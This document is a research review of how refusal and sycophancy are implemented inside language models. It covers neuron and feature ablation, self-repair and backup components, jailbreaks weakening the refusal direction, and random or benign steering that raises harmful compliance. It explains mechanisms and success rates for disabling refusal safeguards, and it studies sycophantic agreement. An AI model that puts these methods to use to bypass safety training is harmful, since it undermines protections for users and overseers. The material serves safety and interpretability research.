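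Some of the changes may also come from zeroing itself. For this reason, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that accept images as well as text, uses mean ablation, replacing activations with their averages on safe requests.

### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Liu and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in a few neurons in Qwen, spread out in Llama and shielded from neuron removal in Gemma. They compared their ranking with gradient methods, which estimate a neuron's importance from how much a tiny change in its activity would alter the refusal gap. The table shows how far the gap fell after they removed 50 neurons.

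| Model | Ranked by perturbation probing | Ranked by the best gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 43% |

The three larger Qwen models depend more on their top 50 neurons than the Llama models do. But the smallest Qwen model lost no more than the Llamas, and much of the difference between the families disappears when Llama's neurons are ranked better. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 50 neurons ended five of 12 refusals. Removing 1,000 ended all 12, but about half of the replies were garbled.

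Refusal in Llama may also look spread out because the score is based only on the first token of the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the neurons that mattered most for the first token ended none of 16 refusals, while removing those that mattered most for a later token ended 14. Oddly, removing the neurons for the first four tokens together ended only one.

Removing neurons did not change the gap in Gemma-2-9B or Gemma 4, but shrank it by 39% in Gemma-3-4B. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, and later attention layers seem to cancel what the neurons contribute to refusal. The rescaling also makes their simple formula for the coupling inaccurate, so they corrected it for such models.

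Other kinds of removal do work in Gemma-2-9B. When Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 SAE features for harm at a middle layer, the average compliance score on harmful requests rose by 0.85 on their five-point scale. Removing such features at an early layer had almost no effect. Removing them at a late layer raised compliance by 0.75 and changed the wording of refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings, much as in Qwen3-4B. The neurons that carry refusal may be harder to isolate in Gemma 2. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) offers some support for this. It finds the attention heads most aligned with refusal in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but scattered across earlier layers in Gemma.

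### Does opposition concentrate a behavior?

Liu and colleagues propose a reason why some behaviors depend on a few neurons. A pretrained model tends to go along with whatever it reads, so training it to refuse means countering that tendency. In their account, a small set of feed-forward neurons does this, and the tendency returns when those neurons are removed. They call this an opposition circuit. Behaviors that later training doesn't oppose stay spread across attention, in what they call a routing circuit, and removing neurons doesn't affect them. Liu and colleagues tested eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B, removing the top 50 neurons for each.

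| Behavior | Does later training oppose pretraining? | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | 64% |
| Resisting sycophancy | Yes | 80% |
| Choosing between English and Chinese | No | 0% |
| Recalling facts | No | 0% |
| Starting step-by-step reasoning | No | 0% |
| Recognizing mathematics | No | 0% |
| Using a software tool | No | 0% |
| Writing code | No | 0% |

Removing too few neurons does not fully explain the null results. Zeroing 200 language neurons never produced Chinese in reply to an English prompt, and zeroing 200 neurons for facts eliminated at most one of 16 answers. Yet adding a single direction to the residual stream switched the reply to Chinese for 99% of 580 English prompts. A direction can therefore control a behavior that has no small set of indispensable neurons, though adding a direction worked in only three of 19 models.

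All eight results fit the hypothesis, but only two of the behaviors count as opposed to pretraining. If two of the eight had responded to removal by chance, the probability that they would be these two is 1 in 28. The classification is also uncertain, because the paper's text describes tool use in Qwen as opposed while its table marks it as not opposed. Liu and colleagues handle this case with a second condition, that the opposition must be concentrated in feed-forward neurons, which comes close to assuming the result.

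Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 are harder to explain, since training presumably opposes the same tendency in them, yet removal had no effect. It's also doubtful that refusal opposes pretraining. Yu and colleagues' pretrained models already refused many harmful requests before any safety training, and removing a small set of neurons ended those refusals. Liu and colleagues themselves report a refusal gap of about +4 before later training and +16 after it. A positive gap means the model already leaned towards refusing, so the later training strengthened that tendency instead of reversing one.

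Herring and colleagues' results slightly favor the hypothesis. In pretrained models, they found neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but removing these neurons mostly changed the content of the replies, not whether the model refused. But seven of the eight pretrained models refused at most 20% of the requests, so there were few refusals to eliminate. In the eighth, Qwen2.5-72B, removing the neurons reduced refusals from 35% to 21%.

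Researchers also disagree about which weights change when a pretrained model is trained to refuse. Liu and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B, all the sizeable changes were in the attention weights and none were in their 50 neurons. They infer that training redirects signals through neurons that already existed. But when Zhou and colleagues put the pretrained attention weights back into Llama-2-7b-chat, the model stayed almost as safe as before, so changes to attention can't account for most of its refusals.

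### Sycophancy neurons

Sycophancy, the other behavior that responded to removal, means agreeing with users when they are wrong. After Qwen3.5-2B answered a factual question correctly, Liu and colleagues asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The intact model gave in on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%), and on none after they removed 20 neurons. In Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons reduced the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

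This also suppressed useful corrections. On 200 questions built on a false claim, the intact 2B model corrected the claim 51.5% of the time. Removing ten neurons reduced the rate to zero, while doubling the activity of ten neurons raised it to 88%. Multiplying their activity by five made the replies less coherent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model second-guess what has been said, which helps when the user's claim is false and hurts when the model's own answer is right. A simpler explanation is that removing them makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes". The score used to identify them compares "No" with "Yes" as the first word. Without them, the model replies to "Are you sure?" with "Yes, I am absolutely sure". When asked whether London is the capital of France, it replies "Yes, that is correct", then adds that London is the capital of the United Kingdom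 and Paris is the capital of France. The second reply still contains the correct fact, so a correction rate of zero may overstate the loss if the scoring relied on how the reply began.

The neurons also work together. Removing either of two important neurons alone changed the 2B model's answer to one or two of 16 prompts, while removing both changed its answer to five. Like the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found, these neurons look less important when tested one at a time.

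Across nine models, removing 200 neurons shrank the sycophancy gap by 5% to 81%. The gap fell by 58% in Gemma-2-9B, where removing refusal neurons had no effect, so how concentrated a behavior is doesn't depend only on the model family. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell by 30%, but the model still corrected all 16 false claims.

These results cover only some forms of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) lists several others, including biased feedback on a user's work and repeating a user's mistakes. Other researchers also locate sycophancy in attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) finds the signal in a small share of Gemma 3's heads, mostly in the middle layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes switching off every head and then restoring the most important ones. Restoring two of Gemma-2-2B's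 208 heads returned sycophancy to its normal rate of 32%. Restoring one of Phi-4's 1,600 heads produced a rate of 41%, but this was not the model's normal behavior, since the intact model agrees with wrong opinions only 1% of the time.

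## Backup parts and why they often fail to protect refusal

Some parts of a model look unimportant when researchers remove them one at a time but matter when researchers remove several together. This may be because other parts make up for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Erasing one direction, a small part of a model, ends most refusals in many models, which suggests that refusal often lacks good backups of this kind.

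### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported the first backup parts in 2022. In GPT-2 Small, they found attention heads that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, and other heads that took over the copying when the researchers switched off the first group.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed the attention output of one layer at a time by replacing it with the layer's output on other prompts. They tracked the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is the token's score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities.

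McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer is removed, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. Removing a layer also deprives later layers of information, so the researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

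The later layers changed their output after the removal. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less after the removal. At middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. The effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although McGrath and colleagues concede that the comparison is loose because the later layers don't fully make up for the loss on average.

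Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But Chinchilla also has backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network and so reward backups, but they call this conjecture.

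### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and tested them on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

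Part of this recovery comes from normalization rather than backup parts. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left in the stream. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges what remains by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

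Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. This kind of repair would do little for refusal because it multiplies the logits of all tokens by about the same factor. If the logit for "Sorry" has fallen below the logit for "Sure", it stays below.

Another part of the recovery comes from cancellation. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. If the first component is removed, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. By the formula above, this counts as repairing 70% of the damage, even though no other component has taken over the missing one's work. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in final feed-forward blocks to a few neurons that cancel in this way, though the neurons differed between prompts.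 In one small model, no neuron ranked among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Such cancellation is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if both layers write vectors of equal length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one's contribution. It cancels more when the earlier layer writes more. Removing a layer therefore also reduces the later layer's cancelling output, so the damage looks smaller than the removed layer's output would suggest.

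Cancellation can't explain every case of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda also describe evidence that those heads are real substitutes. When the backup heads received the same residual stream that the main name-copying heads read, they copied names too. One explanation is that the stream carries a signal that a name still has to be copied, and the first capable head to read it copies the name. If that head is missing, the signal remains for the next one. Rushing and Nanda note that some more basic heads, such as those that look at the previous token, don't seem to have substitutes.

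*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for compensating parts only after deleting something. The paper instead varies the amount removed and measures how the effects of other directions change. A full deletion alone doesn't distinguish a part that replaces the removed one from a part that had been cancelling it, because both can raise the logit afterward.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

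Some models also recover by correcting themselves in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. When asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering continued.

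Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and produced something better than its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in fewer than 1% of answers. No model started again in 7,892 runs without steering. These counts include only explicit restarts, so they miss any recovery that happens without one.

Internal monitoring explains only part of the recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections less likely. They also found 26 SAE features associated with correction. Zeroing these features lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not lower the rate of restarts.

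An instruction to get back on track raised the rate of successful recovery to only 14.8% of steered answers. The experiment tested staying on topic, so it doesn't show that a model steered away from refusal would return to refusing. The result fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can protect its refusals if the reasoning itself isn't steered.

### The redundancy ratio

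To find out whether parts back each other up, researchers can remove them separately and then together. The redundancy ratio for three parts is

effect of removing A, B and C together / (effect of removing A + effect of removing B + effect of removing C)

and the ratio for two parts leaves out C. A ratio of 1 means that the effects simply add up. A ratio below 1 means that the parts overlap, but it doesn't follow that one can replace another, as these invented cases show.

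| How two parts are arranged | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does a separate job | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same job needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each can nearly replace the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |

Good backups therefore produce a ratio far above 1. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are an extreme case, with a ratio in the hundreds of thousands, measured by perplexity.

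Kendiukhov found ratios below 1 in Geneformer, the model of cells. He removed features tied to related biological processes and measured the effect on features at layer 17. The median ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs, and the average was 0.59 for seven triples. If removing each feature alone has an effect of 1, removing two together has an effect of 1.48 and removing three has an effect of 1.77, so the second feature adds 0.48 and the third adds 0.29. An eighth triple, which combined two processes, had a ratio of 0.56.

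Kendiukhov calls this massive redundancy, and the features clearly overlap. But if they were protective backups, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and this happened in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Each triple took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so removing the earliest may already have weakened the others, as in the second row of the table. The low ratios are therefore better evidence of shared pathways than of backups. They also come from only eight triples in a model that doesn't process language.

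### Dormant refusal features

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for backup parts in refusal itself. They searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for SAE features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer, and tested them on 861 harmful prompts. The search produced 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing the features selected for each prompt led to a harmful answer for 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen active features did so for five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

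About two thirds of the selected features in each model (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama) were not active on the prompts they seemed to matter for. Zeroing a feature that is already at zero does nothing, so these features should have been irrelevant. Prakash and colleagues tested this by repeating the removal without them.

| Model | Features selected | Inactive on the prompts | Harmful answers, all selected features removed | Harmful answers, inactive features left in place |
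|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,538 | 1,656 | about 284 | 103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 110 | 77 | about 603 | 372 |

(The counts in the fourth column follow from the percentages of the 861 prompts.)

Leaving the inactive features in place preserved refusal on 64% of the prompts where the full removal had broken it in Gemma, and on 38% in Llama. Some of these features must have become active once the others were gone, so refusal in these models evidently has backups. In Llama, however, removing only the active features was enough to break refusal on most of the prompts where the full removal had done so.

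In a further test, Prakash and colleagues removed the active features and watched the rest. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features then switched on, about 97% of them at the marker that opens every text. A transformer processes text from left to right, so its activity at that marker can't depend on the request that follows. A feature that switches on there is reacting to the removal, not to anything harmful in the prompt. It may still affect the reply, because later tokens can draw on the marker, but it would push generally towards refusal instead of acting as a backup check for harm.

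Gemma's dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues forced such features on during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful and, at higher settings, as illegal. This is good evidence that the features can produce refusals. Llama gave only garbled hints of refusal in the same test. The exact sets of features are also uncertain, because separately trained SAEs learn different ones. Prakash and colleagues cite a study in which only about 30% of features matched between training runs.

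### Failing open

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current models fails open, like an electric lock that unlocks when the power is cut. A lock that stays locked fails closed. They acknowledge that several directions contribute to refusal. But when they erased only the main refusal direction in four models, harmful compliance rose sharply in all of them, so the remaining directions did not keep refusal working. They propose a training method that builds in separate routes to refusal.

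Researchers usually erase a direction at every layer and every token, which may help explain why self-repair doesn't protect refusal. If a later head writes the refusal signal again, the next erasure removes that too. A backup can work only if it uses a different direction that the parts producing the reply can read. By contrast, McGrath and colleagues removed only one layer's output, so later layers could supply it again. Their 70% recovery is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a whole direction is blocked.

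*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) supports this picture, in which many components write to one shared direction. It reports that feed-forward blocks write towards the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. Losing one of these components may matter little if others remain, but erasing the direction removes the effect of them all.

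Backup routes protect refusal less when they depend on the same signal. Suppose a model has three routes to refusal, any one of which is enough, and an attack has a 0.2 probability of disabling each. If the routes fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If they all depend on one signal, and the attack has a 0.2 probability of disabling it, the probability that all three fail is 0.2, which is 25 times as high.

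Real routes could fail separately, or together when a signal they share fails. If the shared signal fails with probability 0.2 and each of three routes also fails independently with probability 0.2, refusal fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.992, or about 0.206. With only one route, the probability would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. More backups cannot bring the risk below 0.2, because every route depends on the shared signal.

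Repeated attempts make the difference larger. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 8% against three independent routes and 89% against three that share a signal. Attackers also choose prompts that work, so failures that look independent under random damage may be correlated under attack.

Having several routes to refusal doesn't help if each one handles a different kind of request. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, for example, the features for refusing questions about the model did not make up for the loss of the features for refusing harmful requests.

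### What adversarial prompts change inside a model

Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, leave all of the model's parts in place. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds, including some optimized by a program and some written by people. All six weakened the refusal direction in most cases, by as much as 83% compared with the plain harmful request. Methods that look very different therefore share an internal effect.

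A weaker refusal direction doesn't always mean that refusal fails. In an unmodified Llama-2-7B, the six kinds of prompt produced harmful answers at rates between 1.1% and 58%. The direction could also weaken because the attack stops the model from recognizing the request as harmful, in which case the missing refusal would only be a consequence of failed detection.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, tried to separate these possibilities in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They collected requests that the models refused in plain form but answered in an adversarial version. Only 2% to 3% of about 10,000 adversarial prompts qualified. For each pair of plain and adversarial prompts, they measured how much each attention head in the earlier layers contributed to the refusal direction.

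In Llama-3, the adversarial version of a harmful request suppressed 21 of the heads that respond to such requests, strengthened the response of 17 and hardly changed another 80. The corresponding counts in Llama-2 were 20, 19 and 43. Most of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and most of those with a stronger response were in the middle layers. The heads responded about equally to the words of the harmful request itself, but the text that the attack added weakened the response of one group and strengthened that of the other.

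Yin and colleagues then pushed the suppressed heads away from refusal while the models read plain harmful requests. Pushing eight heads raised harmful compliance from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Pushing all of them raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for the same number of random heads. The experiment doesn't show that refusal needs these heads, because it steered them rather than removing them. They describe it as one sufficient pathway, not necessarily the only one.

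Their evidence that the harm signal survives is mixed. Activity in the later layers was lower during successful attacks than on plain harmful requests, by 44% in Llama-2 and 28% in Llama-3. These figures measure the size of the activity but not its sign, so they also include heads that push against refusal.

A detector that reads the models' internal activity gives clearer evidence that, at least in some models, information about harm is still available when the model fails to refuse. On one set of adversarial prompts, Gemma-2B's own refusals scored 0.27 at separating harmful from harmless requests, where 1 is perfect, while the detector scored 0.98. Averaged over ten data sets, the detector raised Gemma-2B's score from 0.47 to 0.85, but Llama-2-7B's only from 0.66 to 0.75.

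In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) used more than 30,000 prompts to map the activity of Vicuna-7B on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and seven kinds of adversarial prompt. Less than 40% of the activity on adversarial prompts stayed inside the region that plain harmful requests occupy, and the shift out of that region was strongest in the low and middle layers. They take this to mean that the model has become less sensitive to the harm in the request.

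The two results can both be right. An adversarial prompt usually differs from a plain request in length and style, which could shift the model's activity even if it still contains information about harm. Gao and colleagues also compressed the activity into a map with few dimensions, which can lose a signal that is still present in the model. On that map, harmful and harmless requests overlapped in most layers, but Wei and colleagues could tell the two apart from the output of about half of Llama-2's heads.

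*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports that different attacks weaken different safety-critical heads in Llama-2, so if the attacks share a target, it is probably not a particular set of heads. Together with Coalson and Hong's result, this suggests that attacks act at different points in the network but weaken the same signal later in it.

### Is the decision to refuse a bottleneck?

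These findings suggest that models detect harm redundantly but decide whether to refuse through a bottleneck. Many heads carry information about harm, and attacks seldom disable them all. But that information has to change the first words of the reply. If it does so mainly through one signal, losing that signal ends refusal even if many heads still detect harm.

Other architectures show a similar separation between detecting harm and refusing. Falcon-Mamba-7B has no attention heads and updates a running summary of the text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect harm from the quantity that sets how much each token changes this summary, but that quantity does not control refusal. The classifier also worked on related models that had only been pretrained, so a model can represent harm before refusal training.

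*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looked for a bottleneck by comparing the effects of pruning a narrow band of layers and pruning the whole model. Pruning a narrow band was as effective against refusal, but not against the ability to write harmful answers. Pruning any band of eight layers, a quarter of the model, left the harmfulness score at 0.61 or above, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model. Refusal therefore seems to block an ability that is spread much more widely through the model than refusal itself.

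Three findings would count against the bottleneck account. If adversarial prompts often succeeded while the refusal signal stayed at full strength, they would not need to weaken it. If researchers restored the signal during an attack and the model still complied, something else needed for refusal would have to be missing. And if information about harm vanished whenever an attack worked, the model's failure to detect harm would be enough to explain why it complied.

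A small experiment that restored the refusal signal supports this account. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied conversations in which questioning a statement weakens a model's refusal. The refusal signal fell in 99 of 105 cases and recovered only partly after the model affirmed the statement again. In 13 selected cases, putting back the missing activity along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11, while an equally large change along a random direction restored it in one.

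The same kind of test gave a weaker result for an attack that fixes the opening words of the model's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that this attack reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier that read the model's activity at the end of the request rated the answered requests as harmful as the refused ones. The attack could not have affected this rating, because the model processes the request before it reaches the forced opening. In a more informative experiment, adding the direction for harm back while the model was replying restored 48% of refusals, compared with 14% for random directions.

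In that model, the decision to refuse may be spread over many directions, but the bottleneck seems to be a short stretch of the reply. In a related test, restoring the signal over the first half of the reply brought back 42% of refusals, about as many as restoring it throughout, while restoring it over the second half brought back 6%. Copying the model's full internal state from a refusal into the early part of the reply brought back 74%. No single direction predicted the decision as well as a classifier that used all the activity.

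The best counterexample is gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI in which no single direction is a bottleneck for refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried three ways of finding a refusal direction in it. Erasing one of the directions turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and erasing another turned none. Erasing the third ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the replies incoherent.

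This result refutes the idea that refusal always passes through one direction, but gpt-oss-20b could still have a bottleneck of another kind, such as its written reasoning. Disabling two sites separately and then together could settle the question. The model would have a working backup if most refusals survived the loss of either site but ended when both were disabled, while the replies stayed coherent. The redundancy ratio would then be well above 1.

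## What random damage does to refusal

If refusal depends on a bottleneck, random damage to a model should usually miss it, just as random failure usually misses a network's hubs. Refusal mostly survives when researchers remove a few random neurons. It is less robust to random changes to all of a model's activity at once, which can make a few refusals fail even when the model still does well on ordinary tests.

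### Adding random vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3, by adding a random vector to the residual stream at one layer. They added the same vector at nearly every token of the request and the reply. A judge model then rated each reply as harmful or safe, with instructions to count nonsense as safe. Random steering raised the share of replies rated harmful from zero to between 1% and 13%.

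In the largest test, Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 vectors on 100 harmful requests. On average, a judge rated 4.6% of replies harmful in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering at that strength lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, so a general breakdown of the model does not explain its failures to refuse. Human raters agreed with the judge on 94 of 100 replies it had called harmful.

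The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%. The 27% seems to come from one category of requests, malware and hacking, in Llama-3-8B, which averaged 17% over all categories. That version also added much longer vectors. The table gives the vectors' length as a multiple of the stream's average length at that layer. The fifth column shows the strength of the original activity, relative to normal, after the model rescales the stream to a standard length. It assumes that the added vector is at right angles to the original activity.

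| Version | Model | Layer | Length of added vector | Original activity after rescaling | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama-3-8B | A third of the way through | 2.0 | 45% | 17% |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | A third of the way through | 1.5 | 55% | 10% |
| Revised | Llama-3.1-8B | Halfway through | 0.75 | 80% | 4.6% |
| Revised | Qwen2.5-7B | Halfway through | 0.5 | 89% | 3.8% |

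Korznikov and colleagues found the middle layers most vulnerable, so changing the layer should have raised the rates. The shorter vectors are therefore the most likely reason the rates fell, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in both versions.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors produced harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests. A low average rate is enough to explain this count, so it doesn't show that more than a third of all directions are dangerous. If every vector had an independent 4.6% chance of producing a harmful answer to each request, about 490 of them would do so at least five times.

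### Could the vectors hit the refusal direction by accident?

Some of the random vectors might happen to point against the refusal direction, but in a space with thousands of dimensions this is very unlikely. The cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction in n dimensions roughly follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Ignoring the sign, its average size is

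average |cosine| = √(2/(πn))

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for random changes to a model's weights. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the average cosine between a random vector and the refusal direction is about 0.012, ignoring sign. Adding a random vector three quarters as long as the stream therefore moves the stream along the refusal direction by an average of about 0.9% of its length, and half the time it moves towards refusal. Even the best match among 1,000 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.05.

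Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 SAE features. Of these, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one request, and 353 led to harmful answers to at least five. The most effective features represent harmless concepts, such as providing a list of options. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. The worst feature, which led to harmful answers to 35 requests, had a cosine similarity of 0.005.

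A vector that worked on a request from one category was often hardly more likely than any other vector to work on a request from another. If it had worked by hitting the refusal direction, it should also have worked on most requests, as erasing that direction does.

These results rule out a direct change along the refusal direction but not an indirect one. Later layers process whatever the researchers add and could turn it into such a change. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can affect each other in this way. Rescaling could also contribute, because if the original activity shrinks to 80% of its usual strength, the refusal signal shrinks with it. Researchers could test both ideas by measuring the refusal signal in later layers while steering in random directions.

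### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers also steer models for ordinary reasons, such as changing their personality or the format of their replies. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors raised harmful compliance by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points for plain harmful requests but often above 30 when they included simple jailbreak text. The effect was hard to guess from the trait. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models refuse more.

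For these vectors, the refusal direction does explain most of the effect. In one of the jailbreak tests, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction accounted for 85% to 91% of the differences between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the percentages are rough, but five such strong correlations are unlikely to be a coincidence.

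This is compatible with the result for random vectors. The trait vectors fell into two groups, one pointing partly towards refusal and the other partly away from it, while random vectors are all almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

Even steering meant only to change formatting can weaken refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models to write in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The share of valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, but the models also gave more harmful answers, especially when an automated attack kept rewriting the requests. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes a model less likely to begin its reply with a refusal. They found the same problem when they steered models to be more compliant, which is less surprising because they used a refusal vector with its sign reversed.

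Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to stop steering vectors from weakening refusal. For each vector, they trained a direction so that subtracting the vector's component along it would restore refusal but keep the vector's intended effect. The table gives harmful compliance rates averaged over three traits and seven kinds of prompt, six of which are jailbreaks.

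| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without its component along the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without its component along the trained direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Taking the refusal direction out of the steering vector reversed only 13% to 45% of the damage. Taking out the trained direction reversed nearly all of it or more, and left the intended effect at 88% to 113% of its original strength, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component of the vector.

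Their method doesn't quite establish this, because subtracting a component can also add something new. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the trained direction is (0.8, 0.6). The steering vector's component along that direction is (0.64, 0.48), and subtracting it leaves (0.36, −0.48), which changes the second coordinate from 0 to −0.48. If a negative value there promotes refusal, the training has added a push towards refusal as well as removing a push away from it. This could explain why the two Qwen models gave fewer harmful answers with the corrected vector than with no steering, though the original vector may also have contained something that promotes refusal.

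### Noise in the weights and in the arithmetic

Peng and colleagues made random changes to the weights of four chat models, rather than to their activity. They drew a random direction in the space of all the weights, scaled it to match the size of the weights in each layer, and moved each model along it by up to half that size. At each step, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model refused. Small changes left refusal intact, but beyond a certain distance refusal collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal survives the safety basin. General ability, however, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

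Peng and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases, so a nonsensical reply would have counted as a failure to refuse. But they report that the models still wrote fluently where refusal had failed, and that other ways of scoring the replies also showed a basin.

Refusal may collapse suddenly because it is a yes-or-no decision. If noise steadily shrinks the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure", the reply doesn't change until the gap reaches zero. The model would then stop refusing eighty blunt requests with similar gaps at about the same distance, while it would start missing exam questions of varying difficulty one by one.

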